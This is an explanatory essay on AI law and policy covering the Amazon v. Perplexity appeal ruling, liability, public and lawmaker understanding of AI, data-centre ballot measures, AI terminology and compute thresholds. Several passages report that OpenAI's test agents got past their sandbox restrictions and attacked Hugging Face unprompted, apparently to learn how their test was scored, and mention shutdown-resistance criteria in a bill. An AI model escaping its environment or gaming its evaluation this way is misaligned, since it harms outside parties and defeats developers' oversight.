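The first federal appeals court ruling on AI agents' access to online platforms came on 4 August 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store. Perplexity declined to add a label identifying the assistant, which would have let Amazon block it.

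Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to help Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the same appeals court let Facebook shut out another company in that case, even though users had willingly shared their passwords with it. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 a trial judge granted Amazon a temporary ban on the assistant.

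The appeals court lifted the ban after looking closely at how the assistant works. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the user's browser fetches a page from Amazon. The assistant then sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for what to do on the page. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the judges decided that the user was accessing Amazon. They ruled out the assistant because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

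The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for using the assistant, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). They stressed that they were not creating a general law of AI agents. On 10 September the court rejected another request from Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon can still bring other claims, such as breach of contract.

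The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position, welcomed the ruling and said it got the technology right. But a developer could now avoid liability under this law by changing which computer sends the request, even if Amazon would notice no difference. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to examine how much a provider does for its users. He thinks a provider that does too much will itself become the legally responsible party, but nobody yet knows how much that is.

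### Agents that nobody told to attack

No customer had asked for anything in the Hugging Face attack. A lawsuit in California will test whether OpenAI is liable. newmoney's *OpenAI*, a Greek news report, says the plaintiff is a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, not Hugging Face. The nonprofit argues that OpenAI switched off some safeguards and kept testing despite signs that its agents could get around their restrictions. It also says that under California law, a company can't escape liability merely because its AI acted autonomously.

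The Amazon ruling could help either side. If agents are tools, their obvious user in July was OpenAI, which was running them itself. But the California law the group relies on covers people who act "knowingly", and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the attack. The case may also fail before a judge reaches that question, because the right to sue belongs to the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data.

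Negligence could be easier to prove because it doesn't require intent. At a discussion in Washington in October, Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said lawyers would pursue the company rather than the model (Keith, 2026). They would need to show that the company owed the victim a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a legally recognised injury.

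*Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026) reports that AI company leaders have said even the best safeguards may not stop agents from doing things nobody authorised. If they are right, a company whose agent causes serious damage could owe nothing in negligence because it took every reasonable precaution.

Congress could change this. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October. Under the bill, companies that build or run agents could face civil and criminal liability for hacking by those agents. One large provider's contract makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a contract can't bind an outsider such as Hugging Face, but it may determine which company pays.

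### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, argued that the internet needed no special field of law. A course on the law of the horse could collect cases about horse sales, races and kicks, he wrote, but students would learn more from studying property, contracts and injuries in general. He also warned that legislators make more mistakes when technology changes fast. He wanted clear general rules, and property rights that people could bargain over.

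Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, replied in *The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach* (1999). He argued that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the way people have built the world. Shopkeepers could usually see that a customer was a child, but the operators of early websites couldn't, so a rule against selling pornography to children worked much less well online, even though its wording still applied. Programmers could change that by building in age checks, and governments could require them to. Lessig thought lawyers could learn from the internet how much they had been relying on physical facts that software can alter.

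The AI cases support Easterbrook on most questions of responsibility. The tribunal in *Moffatt* needed only the ordinary law on careless statements.

Lessig's reply helps more with the Amazon case. The court used a general statute and a dictionary, as Easterbrook would have liked, but the result depended on the product's architecture. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) advises developers to design such products carefully, since a developer whose agent contacts another company's servers directly might lose in court. Amazon could also have blocked the assistant if Perplexity had labelled it. A general law of trespass or hacking doesn't settle whether agents should have to identify themselves, and somebody has to decide that before agents become widespread.

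Easterbrook's approach therefore seems right for deciding who pays after an ordinary harm. It is less useful for deciding how developers should build a system, because judges rarely have a say until something goes wrong.

### Why courts struggle to prevent harm

Courts have advantages over legislatures. They have to give an answer, they hear evidence from both sides, and a higher court can correct a mistake quickly. For example, the appeals court reversed the ban on Perplexity's assistant in under five months. A narrow ruling also limits the damage if the judges chose a bad comparison.

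But courts have to wait for a case. In US federal courts, a plaintiff must show that an injury has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused it and that a court could remedy it. A suitable case sometimes comes along early, though the harm may already have been done. *Distinguishing law and behavioral change* (2006) notes that the first case about harm to an embryo in IVF arose from the loss of an embryo in 1973, about five years before the first IVF birth.

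Judges can order a company to stop before it does damage, but they need good evidence that the damage is likely. To keep its temporary ban, Amazon had to show that it would probably suffer harm that money couldn't repair, and the appeals court found its evidence of security risks limited. Getting a court to stop a test of a new model would be even harder, because the developer holds most of the evidence and the feared accident may never have happened before.

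The parties can also settle before a court answers a legal question that matters to other people, as happened in *Garcia*. Garcia was entitled to settle, but other families and developers still don't know which rule applies.

Lawsuits can prevent some harm because companies take more care when they expect to pay for damage. This works if victims can identify who harmed them and the company can afford to compensate them. It works badly for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, since the company can't lose more than it has. The Washington panel discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Insurers would then have a reason to check a company's precautions before an accident. Judges can't set up such a scheme, so Congress would have to pass a law.

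## Do the public and lawmakers lack concepts, knowledge or agreement?

A senator who has to vote on compulsory insurance for AI accidents might hesitate because she lacks a concept. She thinks of software as a tool that somebody uses, so she can't see who is at fault when agents attack a company without being told to. She might instead lack facts, such as how often agents escape from test environments. Or she might have the concepts and the facts but vote no because she thinks the premiums would drive small companies out of business.

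Complaints about ignorant politicians usually treat missing concepts, missing knowledge and disagreement as one problem, although they need different remedies. A briefing supplies facts, but it won't help someone who interprets them using the wrong concept. Neither a briefing nor a new concept will persuade someone who disagrees because of their values or interests.

Lack of concepts, lack of knowledge and lack of agreement should each show up differently in what people say about AI. People who lack a concept tend to give inconsistent answers to questions that mean nearly the same thing, and learning more facts doesn't make their answers consistent. People who lack facts get factual questions wrong and often change their minds when they hear the right answer. People who disagree describe AI and its likely effects in similar ways but want different things done about it.

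### What people understand by "AGI"

Surveys rarely ask people to explain AGI or superintelligence in their own words. Researchers more often define their terms first. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), 200 US adults read short definitions of "AI agent" and "social intelligence" and looked at pictures of chatbots and robots before answering. Providing definitions makes the answers easier to compare, but it also gives people concepts they might not have had before the survey.

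The best sign of a missing concept comes from a 2023 survey that asked US adults how far away several kinds of AI were. According to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), the median guess was two years for AGI and five for human-level AI, although the two terms mean roughly the same thing. The median for superintelligence was also five years, even though it is supposed to be much harder to build. The medians exclude people who answered "never", and that group may have differed between questions, which could explain part of the gap. Still, many respondents probably didn't know what "AGI" meant.

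Many people also doubt their own understanding of AI. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) reports that 60 per cent of 282 people from six countries had heard of AI but didn't feel confident explaining it to an expert. Explaining something to an expert is a demanding test, since many people who use electricity sensibly couldn't explain it to an engineer.

Factual quizzes can fail to detect missing concepts. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classed people as having high knowledge if they got three questions right. The answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. Someone who follows the news could pass and still have no idea who should be held responsible for an attack by an AI agent.

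### Where experts and the public differ

The public is much more pessimistic about AI than specialists are. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 56 per cent of AI experts but only 17 per cent of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. In November 2026, about six in ten midterm voters told the AP Voter Poll that AI would do more to hurt society than to help it. The poll included roughly 100,000 voters, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026).

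Knowing more about AI might not make the public more optimistic about it. AI experts are more optimistic, but they also have more to gain from AI, and expertise in machine learning doesn't enable them to predict what will happen to a call centre in Ohio. On regulation, the two groups in Pew's survey hardly differed: 58 per cent of the public and 56 per cent of the experts worried more that the government would do too little than that it would go too far.

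AI researchers and the public also give similar answers to questions where nobody has the facts. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compared AI researchers with a sample of the US public on whether AI systems will come to have subjective experiences. The median estimate of the chance that this happens by 2034 was 25 per cent among researchers and 30 per cent among the public.

Experts can lack concepts too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey sent to 1,090 AI professionals, about one in ten of whom replied. Only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Those who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. But most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a fellowship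 for people who already cared about AI risk, so worry may have led people to learn the concepts rather than the reverse.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, doubt that more technical knowledge would settle the argument between people who expect AGI to transform society and people who don't. They find that the two groups disagree on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress will keep its present course. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent researchers to warn about AI, has attributed his pessimism partly to being "mildly depressed".

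This is good evidence of real disagreement, but Fisher and Severini may understate how much the facts matter. Measurements such as METR's time horizons are evidence of whether progress is continuing, even if they can't show where it will end. Someone who expected models to stall in 2025 has had reason to reconsider.

### What lawmakers know

The best-known evidence about lawmakers is a collection of embarrassing moments, several of which Rusbridger retells in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*. In 2018 Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook, how the company could survive if users didn't pay. Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." The same year a congressman questioned Google's chief executive about something on an iPhone, which Apple makes.

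These are anecdotes, and people remember the bad questions without counting the good ones. Rusbridger also asked ChatGPT how many of Britain's 650 members of parliament had the expertise to question AI companies, and it named one, citing her doctorate in computational biology. That answer is a guess rather than a measurement, and it relies on a doctorate, which is a poor test of whether someone can scrutinise a company.

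Surveys of officials are more useful. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Fifty-two per cent said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 30 per cent said they did. Most also thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years. But in 2026, AI data centres became one of the most heated subjects in local politics.

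The officials' answers suggest that some lacked facts and that they disagreed with each other. Between a fifth and a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect areas such as inequality, the national economy or war. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of most risks and benefits, but Democrats were more supportive of nearly every policy. In 2023, 84 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI. Since the two parties expected similar effects and still differed over policy, their disagreement doesn't obviously come from a lack of concepts.

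Local officials may be a poor guide to Congress, whose members can draw on staff, committees and lobbyists. Not all 535 members need to be experts, either, if the rest trust the few who are. Jay Obernolte, one of the two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Ted Lieu, who wants a kill switch in powerful models, studied computer science. Their expertise didn't win either bill enough votes in September 2026, but the dispute over state laws and the Speaker's dislike of regulation were more obvious obstacles than ignorance.

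### Does Washington still treat AGI as science fiction?

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had served on OpenAI's board, gave Congress a different explanation in 2024. In testimony that Fisher and Severini quote, she said that people in policy circles often treated talk of AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while scientists at the big companies pursued it as "an entirely serious goal". On her account, legislators had heard the term but didn't believe it referred to anything they would have to deal with.

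That was much less true by late 2026. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring list other proposals, including one from Representative Ro Khanna to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing more capable AI systems) until safeguards are in place. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would require companies to disclose work on recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits.

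Disbelief is no longer the default it seemed to be in 2024, although a handful of sponsors don't represent all of Congress, and some of their colleagues surely still think the companies are exaggerating. The attack on Hugging Face probably did more to change lawmakers' minds than any definition did.

The terms have become less clear as they have spread. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" in federal documents to mean AI in general. The Sanders and Casar bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents had already got into a secured system in July. A voter who hears that one politician promotes superintelligence and another wants to ban it could easily think they are talking about the same thing. Many officials now take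 the concept seriously, unlike in 2024, but they don't agree on what it is.

### What the data-centre votes show

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local contests about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The industry's side won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Crowell & Moring's statement that voters passed more than 40 measures restricting data centres is therefore slightly wrong. Trackers count the measures differently, and Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites one that counted 45.

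Polls differ more widely on how much AI mattered to the wider election. In NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress and 33 per cent a "major" one, which adds up to the widely quoted 56 per cent. But according to Mills, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan told a Newsweek webinar that only 1 per cent of voters in his survey said AI had driven their vote.

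Both figures can be right, because voters can call any number of issues major but can pick only one as decisive. In the AP Voter Poll, about nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor. If the same was true of the voters NBC interviewed, at least 46 per cent of them put both AI and the cost of living in the top two categories. The 56 per cent therefore shows that AI worried a lot of people, but not that it decided many votes. NBC also asked about AI and data centres together, so the result can't show which of them people had in mind.

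Some people think the data-centre votes were really about AI. On this reading, voters fear losing their jobs or control but have no ready way to say what they want done about it, so they vote against a building, which everybody knows how to oppose. This is about as close as the election comes to a missing concept. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, that the centres represent people's fear of being replaced. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the Newsweek webinar that voters felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any specific thing AI was doing.

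Exit polls give this reading some support. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that people who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who thought AI would help were more open to one. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called the centres "soulless", and some wondered whether they were for surveillance.

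A simpler reading is that people acted on the harm nearest to them. Barry Blankenship started a campaign in Trenton, Ohio, after developers proposed two data centres near his home. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that residents there talked about electricity bills, noise, water and secretive officials. In Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), an organiser in Florida said that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door he knocked on.

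People's own explanations mostly fit this second account. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults, 65 per cent opposed having a data centre in their community. Respondents then gave their reasons in their own words. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry. But people may give the reason that sounds most respectable, and someone who already distrusts AI is probably quicker to believe that a data centre will use up the town's water.

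The ballots can't settle this question, because they offered no other way to vote on AI. A town can limit a data center's size and power supply, but it can't decide how OpenAI tests its agents. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that many of the measures applied only above a threshold, such as 25 megawatts of electricity, or for a fixed period, such as 180 days. A voter who wanted a law on frontier models and understood exactly what that meant could still vote only on the land-use measure.

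When pollsters asked about AI directly, people readily expressed concern without first turning it into a complaint about electricity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found in September that 71 per cent preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. But "guardrails" is vague, and people who support them may want quite different laws.

Local harm therefore seems to explain better than distrust of AI why these measures reached the ballot, though distrust may help explain why so many people who don't live near a data centre agreed with them. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare people in towns where developers have proposed a data centre with people in similar towns where they haven't, matching them on opinion of AI and electricity prices. If opposition were equally strong in both groups, local harm would explain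 little of it.

The pattern is similar in Congress. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. No bill on frontier models has come close to such a vote. Senators know how to argue about electricity prices, and they also know voters are angry about them now.

### Does a new word or a better explanation change minds?

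Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) tested whether changing the words for AI changes what people think of it in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. In two experiments, with 397 and 622 people, they described decision-making software in the same way but varied what they called it. The name affected how complex people thought the software was and how far they trusted it.

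Larger differences in wording had less effect in a newer experiment. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave US adults seven or eight pages about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half read a version with human-like language, in which models "think" and "make decisions", and the others read the same content in plainer terms. Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading, and the researchers analysed the answers of 815 people who passed a reading test.

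Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Across both technologies, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured the hypothesis that human-like language made no difference, and the other was inconclusive. One of the 12 was how much responsibility people assigned to the developer when an AI system caused harm. Critics of phrases like "digital minds" fear that such language makes people hold companies less responsible. A single reading didn't have that effect, though years of such language still might.

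The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. A label probably matters more when people know little else about a system, and readers of several pages have much more information.

A fifth group in Hou's experiment, of 97 people, read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, they had a worse view of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, which means the data were that many times as likely if their views had changed as if they hadn't. They also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37, but the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which may explain some of the change. Their views on who should be held responsible for harm barely changed.

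Events can have the same effect as the articles, on a larger scale. Between Hatz and colleagues' two surveys of local officials, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. It rose most among Republicans, from 43 to 68 per cent. Other events that year may have contributed, but the officials didn't need a new concept of regulation to change their minds, and seem instead to have learned that there was something to regulate.

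In citizens' juries, a small group drawn from the public questions experts and argues for several days before voting, which is very different from reading for half an hour. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues ran two five-day juries on AI in Britain, each with 18 people, and published the results in 2021. The jurors had to choose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that could better explain their decisions. They preferred accuracy for medical decisions, but for recruitment and criminal justice they thought explanations mattered at least as much, partly because an explanation helps people find bias and learn what to do differently next time.

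Few of the jurors can have arrived with a settled view on that trade-off, yet they reached a more careful position than many AI principles contain. The study had no comparison group that voted without the five days of discussion, so it can't show how much the explanations changed anyone's judgement. Still, it is evidence that ordinary people can think about AI without new vocabulary.

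## Can shared definitions and new terms help?

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would from then on call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump rechristens artificial intelligence as ‘super intelligence’, dismisses AI risk concerns* reports that he had first polled his followers on social media and dropped "Supreme Intelligence" because it was losing badly, which he blamed on its association with the Supreme Court. According to The Straits Times' *Trump renames AI ‘super intelligence’ as leaders jostle over dangers*, he argued that "artificial" undersold the technology and hoped the rest of the world would adopt the new name.

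A week later he made the change official in an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The voluntary accord he signed with six technology companies that day also uses the name. The United States had just announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, China called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

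California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded on 30 September by ordering state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". In the order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*, he accuses those behind the renaming of failing to act on known risks. Business Standard's *California governor Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that he also signed laws that day on AI-related job losses and workplace surveillance, so the dispute over the name didn't delay California's lawmaking.

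Trump continued to push the term "super intelligence", saying after the midterm elections that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies listed on the stock market, would make it mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably require a full rulemaking process with a cost-benefit analysis, and that companies could challenge the rule in court as compelled speech.

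### What the new name blurs

The order's definition of "Super Intelligence" doesn't match its reason for adopting the name. In the full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, Trump justifies the change by what "today's frontier systems" can do. But the definition covers everything that federal law calls artificial intelligence, including spam filters. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* quotes that law, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set.

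Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, so "superintelligence does not exist yet" is true in their sense but false in the government's. An official who wants to warn colleagues about AI far beyond human ability now needs a longer phrase. Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, told the BBC that the new usage exaggerates what AI can do today and doubted that it would stick, according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*.

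The new term also creates more mundane problems for lawyers. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* warns that a federal document may be about artificial intelligence without using that term, so a company that searches for the old term could miss a rule. Mondaq adds that federal wording may diverge from state laws and international technical standards. These problems are minor, and a lawyer who knows about the order can avoid most of them.

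The old name, "artificial intelligence", was partly marketing too. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, recalls that the computer scientist John McCarthy chose it in 1955, in a funding proposal for a summer workshop, largely to set his project apart from the rival field of cybernetics. People argued for decades about whether machines deserved the word "intelligence", but engineers built useful systems anyway. A poor name does little to help people understand a technology, though it doesn't prevent them from understanding it.

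### Attempts to define AGI

"AGI" causes similar confusion, and researchers have tried harder to fix it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares existing definitions and finds that each depends on what its author thinks is worth doing. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid work such as raising children. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an unfamiliar American home and make coffee. The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman suggested testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. A system could pass one of these tests and fail another.

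Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a common scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the top 10 per cent, and a "virtuoso" the top 1 per cent. A "superhuman" system beats everyone. They rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow. They reserved the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that is both general and superhuman.

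The scale clarifies what people disagree about, since two experts can agree that a system is superhuman at chess and argue only about how general it is. But Morris and colleagues didn't supply a set of tasks, so people who choose different tasks can give the same model different levels. They also left out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this puzzling because a test of physical skill is no harder to design than a test of mental skill. They see the omission as a choice to value mental work above manual work.

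In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and a large group of co-authors published *A Definition of AGI*, which does supply tests. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they chose ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. They gave each ability ten points and adapted human tests to score models.

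| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

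The separate scores are more useful than the total. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics but couldn't remember something it had learned a few days earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model could score 90 per cent and still be severely limited by this lack of memory. A total works better for people, because someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. Models don't follow that pattern, so two models with a total of 57 could be good at very different things.

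Older criticisms of intelligence testing also apply here. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 complaint that intelligence is "what the tests test". Hendrycks and colleagues gave speed the same weight as mathematics, and a different weighting would have produced a different score from the same results. The bigger weakness for a regulator is that the score doesn't measure danger. A model with no long-term memory might still be very good at breaking into computers.

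### Doing without the term

A larger group led by Blili-Hamelin proposed giving up on AGI as a goal in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They argue that the shared word makes researchers look as if they agree when they don't, and that nobody can properly test claims of progress towards a goal that hasn't been clearly defined. Like O'Sullivan on "alignment", they object that the word makes a political choice look technical. Developers who promise a system for everything can also put off saying what it is for and whom it should help. The group wants researchers to pursue many specific goals instead, and to involve more of the people those goals affect.

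Most of this is sensible advice for researchers. It is less helpful to legislators, because companies are building general systems, and the EU's first draft of the AI Act showed that a law dealing only with specific purposes doesn't cover them well. The final Act does not use the term. It covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks, so nobody has to decide whether they match a human. That wording is vague at the edges, but lawyers can apply it to existing models.

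### "Hallucination", "rogue" and "escape"

Some of the disputed words describe what AI systems do. Sinha objects to "hallucination", the usual term for a chatbot's false statements, because a person who hallucinates normally perceives the world correctly. The word therefore suggests that a false statement is a brief lapse in a language model that normally does the same. Sinha argues that the model has no idea of truth and performs "the exact same operation" whether its output is true or false. If so, the term hides that errors are a normal product of the system.

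That is a good argument against the word, but the claim about the mechanism is too strong. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced what determined whether one of the company's models answered questions about people. The model refused by default, but a separate set of internal features that responded to familiar names switched the refusal off. Some invented answers arose when a name activated these features but the model had no other information about the person. A developer can look for that fault and try to repair it, which would be impossible if the model produced true and false answers in exactly the same way.

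The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers "confabulation" to "hallucination" as the term for false statements by AI. Psychologists use the word when patients fill gaps in their memory with things that never happened. It fits the mechanism better, but it still compares the software to a patient, and far fewer people know what it means. Most news reports could use "false statement" instead.

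Sinha also criticises phrases such as "rogue agency" and "sandbox breakouts" in coverage of the Hugging Face attack. A sandbox is a restricted environment for running software. "Breakout" and "escape" suggest a prisoner who wants to be free, and "rogue" suggests a disobedient employee, so these words can draw attention away from whoever built the sandbox and started the test. In Hou and colleagues' study, readers held developers no less responsible after reading milder words such as "think", but "rogue" is more loaded.

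The best defence of such language is that it helps people predict what a system will do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because that is the most effective way to explain it. METR did this when it concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their test's scoring worked. That explanation is less literal than a list of the commands the agents ran, but much more useful to an engineer, who can see from it that the scoring should be kept out of reach next time.

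Freire and colleagues want to separate claims about what a system can do from claims about what it understands or feels. They suggest calling AI agents "agentic tools", which they define as systems that pursue goals with some independence while people set those goals and the conditions of use. The term is a useful reminder that somebody is in charge. But using it means assuming that people did set the goals, and after July an investigator would want to check that, among other things.

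Banning these metaphors probably wouldn't achieve much. Freire and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and saw a chase. People who see intentions in moving shapes will also see them in software that writes fluent English, whatever journalists call it. Legal texts need more care, but they can usually avoid the metaphors. A duty to report when "an AI system gains access to a computer without the owner's permission" covers the July attack, and nobody has to decide whether the agents "escaped".

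### How a word becomes a legal trigger

A definition matters most when a law or contract attaches consequences to it. In OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology didn't extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. A declaration from the board could have denied Microsoft access to a product worth billions. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which AGI meant systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration.

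Trump's renaming has had no such consequences so far. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order changes no statute, puts no duties on companies and contains no penalties. But the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and any changes to the existing definition of AI. Many procurement rules, grant programmes and reporting duties refer to the existing definition, according to Mondaq, so if Congress rewrote it, the technology they cover could change all at once. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal.

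A good trigger has to be something a company can check before it breaks the law. A company can't check whether its model is "powerful" or "frontier" without further explanation of those terms, so legislators used a numerical threshold.

### Counting operations

The usual number is the amount of computation that went into training. A standard estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in training. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which brings the total to six.

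Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and Meta's model took nearly four times that many. Its provider has to notify the Commission and can try to show that the model doesn't pose those risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations, and Meta's model used only 38 per cent of that. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to cross California's threshold.

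Small differences in wording can move a model across a threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. With the active parameters and V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. With all the parameters, it gives 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The first figure is correct because inactive parameters add no computation, but an official who used the headline parameter count for N would wrongly conclude that the model exceeds the threshold.

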